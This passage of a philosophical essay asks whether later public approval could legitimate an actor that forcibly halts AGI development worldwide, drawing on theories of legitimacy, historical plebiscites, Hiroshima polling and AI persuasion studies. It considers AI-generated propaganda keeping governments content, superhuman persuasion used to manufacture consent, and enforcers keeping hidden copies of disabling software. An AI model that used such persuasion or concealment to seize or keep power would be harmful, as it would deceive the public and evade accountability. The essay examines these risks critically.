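The halt could create a favoured group of this kind. If an American company shut down the world's laboratories, many Americans might take pride in it, and Aytac's amendment might let their approval count towards the regime's legitimacy among them. He agrees that people in this position form their beliefs badly, but objects that bad reasoning is not the same as domination. That seems right about states, but it does little to show that the approval is a form of consent. Valid consent requires some understanding of what one is agreeing to, and national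 pride doesn't provide it.

Glen Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, doubts that anyone can apply the test. On his reading, the test is whether people would accept a regime if its power had not shaped them, and he thinks this question often has no definite answer. Without the indoctrination, a citizen might have lived many different lives, rejecting the regime in some and accepting it for his own reasons in others. Newey expects people to pick whichever imagined life suits their existing politics.

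He also thinks the test would reject sound beliefs. Schools teach obedience, but they also teach Boyle's law about the pressure and volume of gases, and compulsory attendance doesn't make anyone doubt that law. He calls the general problem a power loop. When an authority tries to justify itself to the people under it, it uses the power it is trying to justify, so the attempt raises the doubt it was supposed to settle.

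Newey's first objection is less damaging if the test tells people about their history without changing it. Someone could show the woman who approves of the halt the regime's instructions to its textbook writers, then ask her again. The power loop is harder to avoid, because her answer may depend on who explains the instructions to her, and under a worldwide regime that person might work for the enforcer.

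### Every institution shapes the people who approve of it

Parliaments, churches and families all shape people who later approve of them. If that alone made approval invalid, hardly any institution would have valid approval. Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene make a version of this argument in *Can Power Be Self-Legitimating?* (2019), drawing on the sociologist Max Weber. They hold that a government may help produce its own acceptance and still be legitimate, provided people see its rule as fitting their values and do not obey merely out of fear or self-interest.

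They also ask Williams to explain what is wrong with power that produces its own acceptance. If he answers that rulers ought not to use power to influence beliefs, he relies on the kind of moral premise he wanted his theory to avoid. If he answers that such power is incompatible with politics, he assumes what he has to prove. He might say that a state that produces its own acceptance has failed to provide real political order, but they think this would be very hard to show.

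Enzo Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, defends the last of these answers. He argues that people cannot judge whether they live under a political order or under disguised warfare if their rulers have distorted their picture of the world. He compares this to academic publishing, where an editor would be reckless to let a scholar review her own paper. She may understand the paper better than anyone, but people are unreliable judges of their own work. The same goes for a regime that supplies the reasons for approving of it. Rossi adds that this discredits only the review, and the paper might still be good.

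Rossi wants to find out how far the effects of power on people's beliefs can be reduced, though he doesn't hope to remove them altogether. He also expects the distortion to be worse where power is more unequal. This seems to me the best reply to the objection. A democracy's schools teach children to approve of democracy, but the children also hear from opposition parties, foreign broadcasters and parents who despise the government. Power would be extremely unequal under an actor that had overpowered every government on Earth, so its subjects would have much more reason to doubt what they had learned from it.

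### False counts and votes without a choice

A regime that wants approval can invent it. Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in France in November 1799, and his new constitution took effect on 25 December, while men were still signing registers for or against it. The official result, according to the history website Napoleon & Empire, was 3,011,007 in favour and 1,562 against.

In 1972 the historian Claude Langlois checked the records and found that only about 1.5 million had voted yes. Napoleon's brother Lucien, the interior minister, had added some 900,000 votes to the civilian totals and credited the army and navy with about half a million more. The government published the result on 7 February 1800, or 18 Pluviôse in the revolutionary calendar, according to Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *On 18 Pluvôise Year VIII, results of the plebiscite are published*. Langlois called his article a study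 of the "coup d'état of 18 Pluviôse", as if the false count had been a second seizure of power.

Correcting the figures halves the yes vote but still leaves about a thousand votes in favour for every one against. That ratio is weak evidence of opinion, because a man who voted no had to sign his name to that vote when the government was already in office. Most eligible voters stayed away. Voters also had no chance to see what the previous system might become. The historian Crook points out that the old system was showing some signs of new life. The executive had let the results of the 1799 elections stand, and legislators were considering measures to protect elections and the press.

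Napoleon's nephew Louis-Napoleon did not need a forgery on that scale. He was the elected president, barred from running for a second consecutive term, and on 2 December 1851 he overthrew the constitution. He then asked voters to give him the power to write another. *Les élections législatives sous le Second Empire* (*Napoléon III* magazine, 2022) gives the result as 7.5 million yes and 640,000 no. The final official count was 7,481,231 to 647,292, which historians generally accept as roughly the votes cast.

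The conditions of the vote made its result doubtful as evidence of approval. *La Révolution de 1848 en Corrèze* (1922) describes how the first decree required men to write their opinions in open registers. The government then changed to ballots and moved the vote to 20 and 21 December, but the army had already voted, and Louis-Napoleon had its registers burned. More than a third of France was under martial law after risings against the coup, and the authorities pursued some 27,000 people for resisting it. In Paris, men at the polling stations handed out ballots printed "yes" but none printed "no". It was also unclear what would follow a "no" vote, since Louis-Napoleon had already dissolved the assembly.

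Some of the approval for Louis-Napoléon's coup of December 1851 was surely real, because he had won nearly three-quarters of the vote in a competitive election three years earlier. But nobody can now tell how many men voted for him only because they saw no alternative. In November 1852 more than 7.8 million voted to make him a hereditary emperor, according to Fondation Napoléon's *Les "2-Décembre" napoléoniens* (2019). In May 1870 about 7.4 million approved his reforms. That September, after Prussia captured him, a crowd in Paris proclaimed a republic and hardly anyone defended the empire.

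Bluche (2024), in *L'adhésion plébiscitaire*, remarks that the best way to discredit a referendum in French politics is to call it a plebiscite in disguise, as critics of Charles de Gaulle often did. The charge was not quite fair to de Gaulle, who lost the 1969 referendum and resigned the next day.

### Praise from people who are afraid

Fear keeps opponents quiet, and it can also make them cheer for the victor. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means expressing in public a preference one does not hold in private. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people weigh the discomfort of lying against the penalties for honesty. Those penalties shrink as more people speak out, so each person has a threshold, the share of others who must openly oppose a regime before she will.

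Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, illustrates this with ten people whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. At first only the person with a threshold of 0 protests, so open opposition is 10%. Then an experience, perhaps a humiliating encounter with an official, lowers the threshold of one of the people at 20 to 10. She joins and opposition rises to 20%, which brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. If the third person's threshold had been 30, opposition would have stopped at 20%.

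A single incident can therefore cut a regime's public support from 90% to 10%, and neither the regime nor its opponents may know beforehand that its support is so fragile. A few months after the East German government fell, 76% of East Germans told pollsters that the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

The courts that reviewed revolutionary governments faced this difficulty too. Under the Grenada conditions, obedience counts only if it comes from support rather than fear, but a judge who sees a crowd cheering cannot tell whether it does so from support or fear.

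Researchers have found partial ways to measure support when people may hide their real views. For *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye and colleagues ran surveys in Russia in early 2015. They showed half the respondents a list of three politicians and asked only how many of them they supported. The other half saw the same list with Vladimir Putin added. Respondents never had to say which politicians they supported, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates Putin's support. If the first group averaged 1.1 and the second 1.9, for example, the estimate would be 80%.

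Frye and colleagues estimated approval at about 80%, not far below the roughly 86% who openly said they approved. Most of the approval therefore seemed sincere, although their later surveys gave less clear results. Asking people about a list of names can reveal lying, but it can't show how they came to hold a sincere opinion, and Russians had formed theirs while the state controlled the main television channels.

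### Wanting only what is left

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) studies adaptive preferences like the circus clown's. Its model is the fox in Aesop's fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour.

Elster suggests that a preference was probably adaptive, rather than learned, if it reverses as soon as the missing option returns. A woman who has lived in a village and then in a city, and now prefers the city, may have learned something about both. She would probably still prefer the city if she had to move back. The fox who called the grapes sour would presumably want them again if the branch dropped. The regime could not allow this test, because its purpose is to keep AGI from becoming an option again.

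Enoch warns against seeing adaptive preferences everywhere. He describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer but lacks the talent, and who chooses philosophy over law. Her choice isn't suspicious if she always preferred philosophy to law, but it would be if she persuaded herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could write great music. Similarly, a man who votes to keep the halt may only be choosing the best option still open. To learn whether his preference is adaptive, a pollster would have to ask whether he would rather live in a world where AGI had been built safely.

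Enoch's point that injustice can make a preference non-autonomous applies to only some adaptive preferences. In Aesop's fable, the fox simply can't jump high enough to reach the grapes, so he has suffered no injustice. But suppose the fox had a right to grapes within his reach, and Aesop took them away. If the fox then stopped wanting them, his indifference would not be autonomous. Enoch also says that if other people improve someone's bad preferences by unjust means, the improved preferences are not autonomous.

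On this account, how much people's contentment under the halt counts depends on whether the halt wronged them, which is the question their approval was supposed to answer. If the halt wronged them, the contentment it caused is not fully their own and cannot excuse the wrong. If it did not, their contentment may be fully their own, but there was no wrong to excuse.

Enoch also thinks that ignoring what a person says she wants, because those wants are adaptive, can violate her sovereignty, her right to the last word on her own affairs. So the votes of people who are content with the regime should still help decide what happens next, even if they prove little about whether the halt was right.

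### Control of the evidence

A regime can also leave people free to think and speak while controlling the information available to them. Enforcing a ban on AI requires some of this control. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, and an unauthorized enforcer would probably go at least as far. It would then forbid the research that could best test its claim that nobody could build AGI safely.

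The enforcer might have an honest reason for secrecy. A paper that proved AGI could be made safe might also explain how to build it, and a record of what a disabled laboratory had achieved might help someone repeat it. But outsiders could not tell whether a secret protected them or the enforcer's reputation. Even a sincere enforcer might not be able to tell, since Rossi's point about self-review applies to honest authors too.

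Rossi recommends tracing where a justifying story came from and comparing it with independent research. His example is apartheid South Africa, whose government defended racial separation with stories about ethnic origins that historical and ethnographic evidence easily refutes. Historians could check these stories because much of the evidence, such as languages and old settlements, did not come from the government. By contrast, most evidence about advanced AI sits in the files of a few companies, and whoever carried out the halt could seize or erase them.

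### A majority by replacement

Approval can also rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 40 of 100 people approve of the halt. Over the following years, 30 of the 100 die, including 12 who approved, and 30 newcomers who grew up under the regime take their place. If 27 of the newcomers approve, approval rises to 55%.

| | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Original population | 40 | 60 |
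| Deaths | 12 | 18 |
| Survivors | 28 | 42 |
| Newcomers | 27 | 3 |
| New population | 55 | 45 |

The halt has gone from a clear minority to a majority. In general, if a share *a* of the original population approves, a share *n* of the newcomers approves, and newcomers make up a share *d* of the new population, then approval is

(1 − *d*) × *a* + *d* × *n*.

With *a* at 40% and *n* at 90%, approval passes 50% once newcomers are more than 20% of the population. In the world as a whole, newcomers would reach that share in less than a generation. After thirty years, people born after the halt would be roughly 40% of humanity, and approval would be about 60%.

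The deaths may also be unevenly split between supporters and opponents of the halt. Old or seriously ill people have the most to gain from AGI in years of life, and some of them would bitterly resent the halt. If 25 of the 30 who died were opponents, approval would reach 62%. Polls suggest that older people are more cautious about AI than this reasoning implies, so the effect might be small or reversed.

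Approval gained through generational change is not necessarily manufactured. Every long-lived law gains or loses support as people die and others grow up, and the young may approve for good reasons. In the example, if 60% of the young approved, overall approval would be only 46%. A majority would require more than 73% of them to approve. If 90% of the young approved when 60% of their parents had disapproved, the regime would need to explain the difference. New evidence might account for it, but so might what the young were taught in school.

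Some governments have changed a territory's population by moving people. Morocco has held most of Western Sahara since the 1970s and has settled many of its own citizens there. In 1991 the United Nations planned a vote on whether the territory would become independent or join Morocco, and the two sides then argued for years about who could vote. By 2000, UN officials had accepted about 86,000 of nearly 200,000 applicants, and more than 130,000 appeals followed. The vote has never taken place. An actor that had halted AGI everywhere would not need to move anyone, because births and deaths would replace the electorate.

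### The evidence that prevention removes

An act of prevention has a further problem that most foundings and coups do not. If it works, nobody sees what it prevented.

Suppose a voter thinks, on the day of the halt, that there is a 50% chance that AGI would have killed everyone. Ten years later, no AI has killed anyone. Under a working halt, she should expect this whether AGI would have been lethal or harmless, so it gives her no reason to move from 50%. It supports neither the advocate who says "we are alive, so it worked" nor the critic who says "nothing happened, so there was no danger."

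Other kinds of prevention usually leave evidence for judging them. Doctors can compare vaccinated towns with unvaccinated ones. Supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq defended it as prevention, but the invaders' own inspectors searched the country and reported the next year that it had no stockpiles of banned weapons. A worldwide halt to AGI development would leave no country where development continued, and the method used to impose it may destroy the systems that inspectors would want to examine.

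Not all the evidence would necessarily be lost. Investigators could study a disabled laboratory's files, if they survived, and researchers could learn something from smaller systems. An actor that cared about preserving evidence could copy the records before disabling the machines. But even complete records would describe the system only as it was on one day, and would not show whether its developers would have noticed and corrected a fault in time.

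Later events could supply evidence too, but they would be more likely to support the critics than the actor. If someone evaded the ban and built an AGI that proved safe, the critics would have strong evidence for their view. If it proved lethal, nobody would be left to admit that the actor had been right. Events could hardly ever vindicate the actor, except through a near miss that people survived.

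This weakens the comparison with Boyle's law. If a pupil distrusts her teacher, she can compress some gas and measure the pressure, so it does little harm that she was taught the law in a compulsory school. A pupil taught that the halt saved the world can't run such an experiment. She has to rely on forecasts and people's reputations, which are what a regime can most easily shape.

### Hiroshima, 1945 to 2025

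The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. Their defenders have always said that they prevented an invasion of Japan, which would have been worse. Pollsters have asked about the bombings for eighty years, and the polls show how approval of such an act can change.

Gallup polled Americans within days of the bombings and found 85% in favour. In a poll for *Fortune* later that year, nearly 23% said the United States should have dropped many more atomic bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender. The *Detroit Free Press* surveyed Americans and Japanese in 1991, as did the Pew Research Center in 2015. Pew asked Americans again in June 2025.

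| Poll | Country | Approve, or say justified | Disapprove, or say not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1945 | United States | 85% | 10% |
| Gallup, 1990 | United States | 53% | 41% |
| Detroit Free Press, 1991 | United States | 63% | 29% |
| Detroit Free Press, 1991 | Japan | 29% | 64% |
| Gallup, 2005 | United States | 57% | 38% |
| Pew, 2015 | United States | 56% | 34% |
| Pew, 2015 | Japan | 14% | 79% |
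| Pew, 2025 | United States | 35% | 31% |

The fall between 2015 and 2025 is partly due to a change in the answer options. In 2025 Pew offered "not sure", and 33% chose it. The decline since 1945 is too large to explain that way.

The first poll came before most Americans knew much about what the bombs had done to people. John Hersey's account of six survivors filled an issue of the *New Yorker* in August 1946. In July, a US government survey had concluded that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the bombs or an invasion. Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war, answered the critics in *Harper's* in February 1947. He wrote that officials had told him an invasion might cause over a million casualties among American forces alone. Meanwhile, American occupation censors restricted what the Japanese could publish about the bombings.

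The victor tried to shape opinion in both countries and only partly succeeded. In the United States, approval fell as younger generations replaced older ones. In 2015, 70% of Americans aged 65 and over called the bombings justified, compared with 47% of those under 30. An advocate of the halt could fairly cite this as evidence that winners do not always control what later generations think. But Americans could read Hersey and the government's own survey, and the Japanese regained a free press within a few years. Each country also kept records that the other had not written.

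The polls also leave open whether to count the approval of Americans, on whose behalf their government acted, or of the Japanese, whom it bombed, or both. A clear majority of Americans called the bombings justified in 2015, but combining the American and Japanese results in proportion to population gives about 44% who call them justified and 47% who do not. That total still omits people in China, Korea and elsewhere whom Japan's surrender freed, and the dead, who had the most serious complaint. Anyone who used later approval as authority for the bombings would have to choose a population and a year, and the answer would depend on that choice.

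### Machines that change people's minds

A victor could also use AI to produce approval. In an online discussion of pivotal acts, one participant suggested that such an act need not anger the world's governments, because propaganda produced by an AGI might keep them content. He said he was outlining possibilities, not making a realistic proposal. Another participant replied that a team able to do this would in effect have become a world government.

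Experiments since 2025 make it more plausible that a victor could produce this approval, though they are far from showing that anyone could do it. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk with an AI that argued for a candidate in a national election. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, a much larger effect than researchers had measured for television advertisements in earlier campaigns. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. The AI mostly offered facts and evidence, and it was much less persuasive when the researchers did not let it use them.

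Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on a larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In the study, 19 AI models argued with nearly 77,000 people in Britain over 707 political issues. It measured people's agreement after the conversations and checked some 467,000 of the models' factual claims. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added much less. The models were most persuasive when they packed in information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

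In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are a stricter measure of persuasion than a change on an opinion scale, because donors give up money.

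These results do not show that a machine could make most of humanity welcome the halt. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, they usually talked with the AI only briefly, and some of the effect wears off. In the 2025 British study, roughly two-fifths of the change remained after a month. In ordinary politics, opponents can also use AI to argue back, but after a halt they could not do so equally, or at all, if the enforcer kept the most capable systems for itself and banned everyone else's.

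### Persuasion and manufacture

An opinion that an AI has changed can still be genuine. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had the AI model GPT-4 discuss conspiracy theories with 2,190 Americans who believed one. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker judged 99% of a sample of the model's claims to be true. Most of these people seem to have changed their minds because they heard good reasons, and few would go back to the theory on learning that the reasons came from a machine.

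Accuracy is therefore part of the difference, though an AI could mislead people using only true statements if it left out those that weakened its case. A better test is whether the method would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. When an investigator publishes the files of a disabled laboratory, people's opinions depend on what the files contain. A system trained to win people over could probably have raised support for the laboratory about as easily as for the actor that disabled it, so people's beliefs afterwards would mainly be evidence of who had been running the system.

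A jury's verdict has value even though a good barrister can also argue either side, because the jury hears barristers for both sides in a court that neither of them runs. If the jury heard only the prosecution, a guilty verdict would show very little, even if the prosecutor was honest and the defendant was guilty. Similarly, a regime could be right about AGI and have approval that was correct but did nothing to justify the regime.

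Highly persuasive AI also poses a problem for Williams's test, which relies on people changing their minds once they understand how they came to approve. A system that could win their approval might also be able to explain its methods without losing that approval. They would then pass the test, but the regime's power would have produced that result too.

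## What would make a later endorsement trustworthy?

An actor with good intentions would know that its power made people's approval hard to trust. It could give up some of that power so that people could examine the halt, condemn it and end it. Writers on AI and on war have proposed several ways to do this.

### Handing the future back

Nate Soares wants whoever ends the danger to pass the larger questions to what he calls "some healthy process". In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* he rules out locking in the values of any company or nation, or of humanity today. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to lock in their morals two thousand years ago. He also doesn't think an immediate worldwide vote to settle everything would work. He wants the actor to make no lasting decisions until the danger and its time pressure are over.

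Soares gives several reasons to expect that a careful group would manage this, most of them about the group's character. He argues that anyone who solves alignment must be unusually competent and sane, and that such people tend to see the hazard in their own power. He adds that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying not to impose their own opinions. In a footnote, he guesses that extrapolating his own wishes would give much the same result as extrapolating everyone's, since his wiser self would probably hand the decision to humanity.

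People who know Soares may find this reassuring, but nobody else can check it, and an actor that meant to keep its power would make the same claims. The argument about competence also doesn't apply to the halt, because an actor might disable the world's chip factories without having solved alignment.

Soares refers readers to the "long reflection", an idea from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord thinks humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk of losing its long-term future is low and stays low, and then reflect on what is worth doing before acting on the answer. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* explains that people would avoid irreversible decisions during the reflection.

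Ord separates escaping immediate danger, which he compares to fighting the latest fire, from building lasting safeguards. This is roughly the distinction between the act and the regime. According to *What is existential security*, a summary of this part of the book, Ord calculates that at a constant risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Safeguards can therefore start out imperfect and improve, so Ord's goal does not require rules that nobody can change.

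The economist Robin Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) lists the lengths that supporters of the long reflection have suggested, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years. Even the shortest would outlast everyone who remembered the halt, so none of them could give the final verdict. Soares would accept a short reflection if it were enough, and thinks it might be quick if aligned AI systems did much of the thinking. A ban on advanced AI would rule out that help, at least for everyone except the enforcer.

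*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* raises a more basic objection. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create one is the sort of decision the reflection was supposed to consider. A halt has the same problem. The regime enforcing it has to exist before the reflection starts, so people would reflect under an enforcer they had not chosen.

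Ord sees some of this danger. He counts a "world in chains", permanently ruled by a totalitarian regime, as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he said that institutions built on the assumption that humanity must never fail, even once, might overreach without anyone recognising it.

### Who chooses the process, and who can check the handover

Whoever designs the reflection decides who takes part, what they may discuss and when they have finished. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed viatopia, an idea related to the long reflection, as a state of society from which people can steer towards something truly good. According to Wiblin, MacAskill compares it to the American Constitutional Convention, which MacAskill thinks locked in a way of deliberating that left room for experiment. But the Convention's process left out most of the people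 it bound. An actor that designed a process for the whole world could exclude people it considered reckless, such as AI engineers, and describe the rest as humanity.

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that viatopia and the long reflection sound liberal in the abstract but "risk illiberalism when implemented". It favours adapting markets and democracy to new conditions over designing radically new institutions. It compares longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, with Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial society but wrongly inferred that only a new kind of society could solve them. Applied to the halt, this argument favours returning power to existing parliaments and courts, which would spare the actor from choosing a process. But many people live under governments they can't vote out, and no existing parliament has authority over a worldwide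 ban.

An actor that says it has handed over power may also find this hard to prove. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990, and after disclosing this in 1993 it let international inspectors compare its records with the uranium it still held. Inspectors have no comparable way to tell whether someone has kept a copy of a program. An actor that had disabled laboratories with secret software could give the United Nations its offices and machines, keep a copy of the software, and still be able to do it again.

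A ruler who resigns normally loses power because other people stop obeying. *Liberty by Design* points out that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, and that institutions fail if their workers leave, so people's ability to refuse limits their leaders' power. Automated armies and offices would remove that limit. An actor that used machines for enforcement could give up every title without losing any power. Outsiders would have better evidence of a handover if enforcing the ban took thousands of people in many countries, any of whom could refuse.

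### No predictable regret

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposes rules for a group that can build an aligned superintelligence but cannot organise an international project. The most important is that the group should commit never to make people predictably regret having supported it or failed to oppose it. She would also have it obey international law, with narrow exceptions. For example, it could sabotage a laboratory that was about to build an AI that would kill millions, if nobody could persuade the laboratory to stop and the authorities could not act in time.

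Kosoy's rule sets a stricter test for the halt than majority approval does, because it protects each person. At a 60% risk of extinction, the 80-year-old woman would rather see AGI built than halted for good. If she let a permanent halt happen, she would predictably regret it, so the rule forbids a permanent halt. But she would rather have a five-year pause that greatly cuts the risk than see AGI built now, so the rule allows the pause.

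Another participant in the discussion objected that the rule left the project free to punish anyone who had not supported it. If two projects were competing, a bystander who couldn't tell which would win would risk punishment whichever she backed. Kosoy answered that she had never imagined punishing people and agreed that the commitment should explicitly rule it out. She added that the project should make no threats. This amendment matters for any later vote because people who expect punishment for having opposed the halt will not vote honestly.

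Under Kosoy's rule, an actor could also avoid regret by changing people's minds. Kosoy would therefore let the project use superhuman persuasion only to argue validly for valid conclusions, and never against the interests of the person it was persuading. A reader asked how an AI would judge the interests of a North Korean soldier who could flee to a bad job abroad or stay and raise his children. Kosoy's outline does not settle this. An actor that wanted a meaningful vote on the halt could avoid the question by leaving the arguing to other people until the vote was over.

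### Breaking the law in order to change it

Customary international law has no legislature, so a state that wants to change a rule has to break it and see whether others accept the change. Goodin (2005), in *Toward an International Rule of Law*, borrows three standards from civil disobedience to tell such a state from an ordinary lawbreaker. A would-be lawmaker must break the law openly, accept the legal consequences and be prepared to have the same rules applied to it as to everyone else.

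An actor that relied on surprise could still be open by identifying itself and giving its reasons when it acts. It is harder to meet the demand that the same rules apply to everyone. NATO governments that called Kosovo an exception were asking for a permission they did not want others to have, which by Goodin's standards makes them poor candidates for lawmakers. An actor that shut down everyone else's AI and kept its own would be claiming the same kind of exception, unless it accepted that others could destroy its system if they judged it dangerous.

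Accepting the legal consequences may be the hardest of all. Protesters who block a road can accept arrest because the police are stronger. If the actor has overpowered the world's governments, nobody can arrest it without its cooperation, so it would have to surrender its leaders and equipment while it could still refuse. Surrender would not prove that the halt was right, but someone who had acted to gain power would be unlikely to surrender.

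### Answering for it afterwards

In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) propose a formal way to hold states accountable for military action against a threat that is neither present nor imminent. A state that wanted to act would make a contract with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the Security Council. It would agree in advance that an impartial body would judge afterwards whether its claims had been accurate and its use of force proportionate. If the body found against it, the state would face penalties. States that had opposed the action would also be held accountable for what they had said, and might have to help pay for reconstruction if the review vindicated the intervener.

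Buchanan and Keohane expected powerful states to try to escape the penalties. An intervener might promise compensation and then not pay, so they suggested that it place assets in escrow before it acts. The 1981 agreements that ended the US–Iran hostage crisis used escrow. A permanent member of the Council might also veto the findings against itself. To prevent this, the Council could decide beforehand to treat votes on the review and its penalties as procedural votes, which cannot be vetoed.

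Penalties work only if somebody else controls the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company expects to gain $10 billion by crippling its rivals' AI projects and will forfeit $30 billion if reviewers condemn it. If it puts the chance of condemnation at 80%, it expects to forfeit $24 billion, which is more than it would gain. If it can hide enough evidence to cut that chance to 20%, it expects to forfeit $6 billion and come out $4 billion ahead. An actor that sincerely believed it was saving humanity would accept almost any penalty, so escrow can discourage opportunists but does little to stop people who are honestly mistaken.

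*Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta 2018) reviews criticisms of the proposal. Some say it would need something close to a world sovereign to bind powerful states. David Luban asks why people under attack should believe the attacker's assurances that its aims are limited. Banta objects that the proposal neglects the harm that follows a preventive war, when a defeated population has good reason to resent the victor.

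Buchanan replies to the first group that interveners need credibility and allies, which gives them a strong incentive to submit. That is plausible for a state that expects to need help in its next crisis, but not for an actor that has just overpowered everyone without help. The halt would also skip the contract and the hearing, the parts of the scheme that let others object before anyone uses force. The review could still happen, and the actor could make it more useful by leaving money and a dated, sealed copy of its evidence and forecasts with a neutral party beforehand. Reviewers could then see what it knew when it acted.

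### Six conditions

A later yes is informative only if people who disapproved would have said no and would have been able to change something by it. Asking what might prevent this gives six conditions for an endorsement of the halt:

1. People can refuse, and their refusal ends the enforcement. Simmons's board members can give consent by staying silent because an objection would stop the chairman from moving the meeting. In 1788 opponents of the US Constitution could have kept their states out of the new union, and in New York they lost by three votes.
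2. People can learn the facts from sources the actor does not control. The law of ratification already requires knowledge of the material facts. For drone strikes, Buchanan and Keohane, in *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, propose an ombudsperson with broad authority to investigate and publicise possible abuses. Independent sources would also help approval to satisfy Williams's critical theory principle.
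3. Critics are safe and can reach an audience. Fiji's judges gave little weight to seven months of quiet under rules that restricted protest. Ord observes that truth contributes more to an idea's success where people encourage rigorous debate. MacAskill (2025), in *How to Make the Future Better*, recommends building communication tools that governments would find hard to censor.
4. Someone else writes the question, runs the vote and counts it. Lucien Bonaparte's invented votes are one reason. Another is how sharply American voters' support for a temporary ban fell once a pollster offered them mandatory standards instead.
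5. The actor fixes the date on the first day and cannot move it. Otherwise it could wait for a good year, or for its critics to die. After five years almost every voter would remember life before the halt, but after thirty many would not. The Security Council's mandate in Iraq had an end point, and the one in Kosovo did not.
6. The actor loses something if people reject the halt. Buchanan and Keohane's escrow and Goodin's demand that lawbreakers accept the consequences both support this.

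Two votes on Indonesian rule show why it matters who runs a vote. In 1969 about a thousand delegates picked by Indonesian officials voted unanimously to keep West Papua under Indonesian rule. In 1999 the United Nations ran a vote in East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded in 1975, and 78.5% of voters chose to leave. But Indonesia had kept control of security, and militias backed by its army killed more than a thousand people that year. The honest count did not protect the voters, so an actor would need to meet both the third and fourth conditions.

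### Three versions of the halt

The conditions apply differently to three ways of carrying out the halt. In the mildest, the actor locks the world's largest AI computers for five years without destroying them, divides the means of unlocking them among governments so that a majority can end the delay early, and then surrenders for judgment. In the second, the actor destroys the computers and enforces a permanent ban itself. In the third, it destroys the computers but hands permanent enforcement of the ban to an international body.

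| Condition | Reversible delay, actor surrenders | Permanent, enforced by the actor | Permanent, enforced by an international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal ends enforcement | Yes | No | No, though members could replace the officials |
| Independent information | Yes, if the laboratories' records survive | Only what the actor releases | Partial, since nobody may do the forbidden research |
| Safe dissent | As safe as under existing governments | Only while the actor tolerates it | Depends on the body's members |
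| Vote run by others | Yes | Only with the actor's permission | Yes, if the body does not run it |
| Fixed date | Yes, and the lock expires anyway | The actor can cancel it | Yes, if the founding agreement sets one |
| Penalties | Yes, through courts and escrow | Only those the actor accepts | Yes, if the actor has really given up its power |

The reversible delay does best by far, but it offers the least protection. A majority of governments could unlock the computers at the worst moment, and a determined state might build new ones within five years. An advocate of the halt could reasonably object that the delay risks everyone's lives to improve the quality of a vote. The delay would still give governments some time to negotiate the treaty that MIRI now seeks.

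An international body would be better than an actor that answered to nobody, because people who objected to the enforcer could press their governments to change its leaders or methods. It would not help people who objected to the ban itself, because the body could not stop enforcing it under a permanent mandate.

Even a perfectly honest enforcer cannot guarantee both that a ban will be permanent and that a later vote can end it. Suppose it published every file, protected its critics and let the United Nations hold a vote in the fifth year, as it had promised. If 60% voted against the ban, the enforcer would have to either stop enforcing it or ignore the result.

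Sincerity can even make an enforcer's promise to obey the voters less reliable. An enforcer that believes everyone will die if the ban ends has a very strong reason to break the promise, and the more certain it is, the less anyone should rely on its word. To make the promise credible, it would have to lose, before the vote, the ability to enforce the ban, as in the version where the actor surrenders.

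Even that version would not make the act reversible. No vote could bring back the people who died during the delay and might have lived if AGI had arrived and gone well. Voters could decide on punishment and compensation, but they could stop only what had not yet happened.

Advocates can fairly reply that a vote to end the ban might also be irreversible, if it led to extinction. One answer is to have a "no" vote replace the ban with supervised research instead of restarting an unrestricted race. Another is to require a two-thirds majority to end the ban. This would guard against a rash repeal, but the ban would survive even if 60% of voters wanted to end it, so its survival would not show that voters approved of it.
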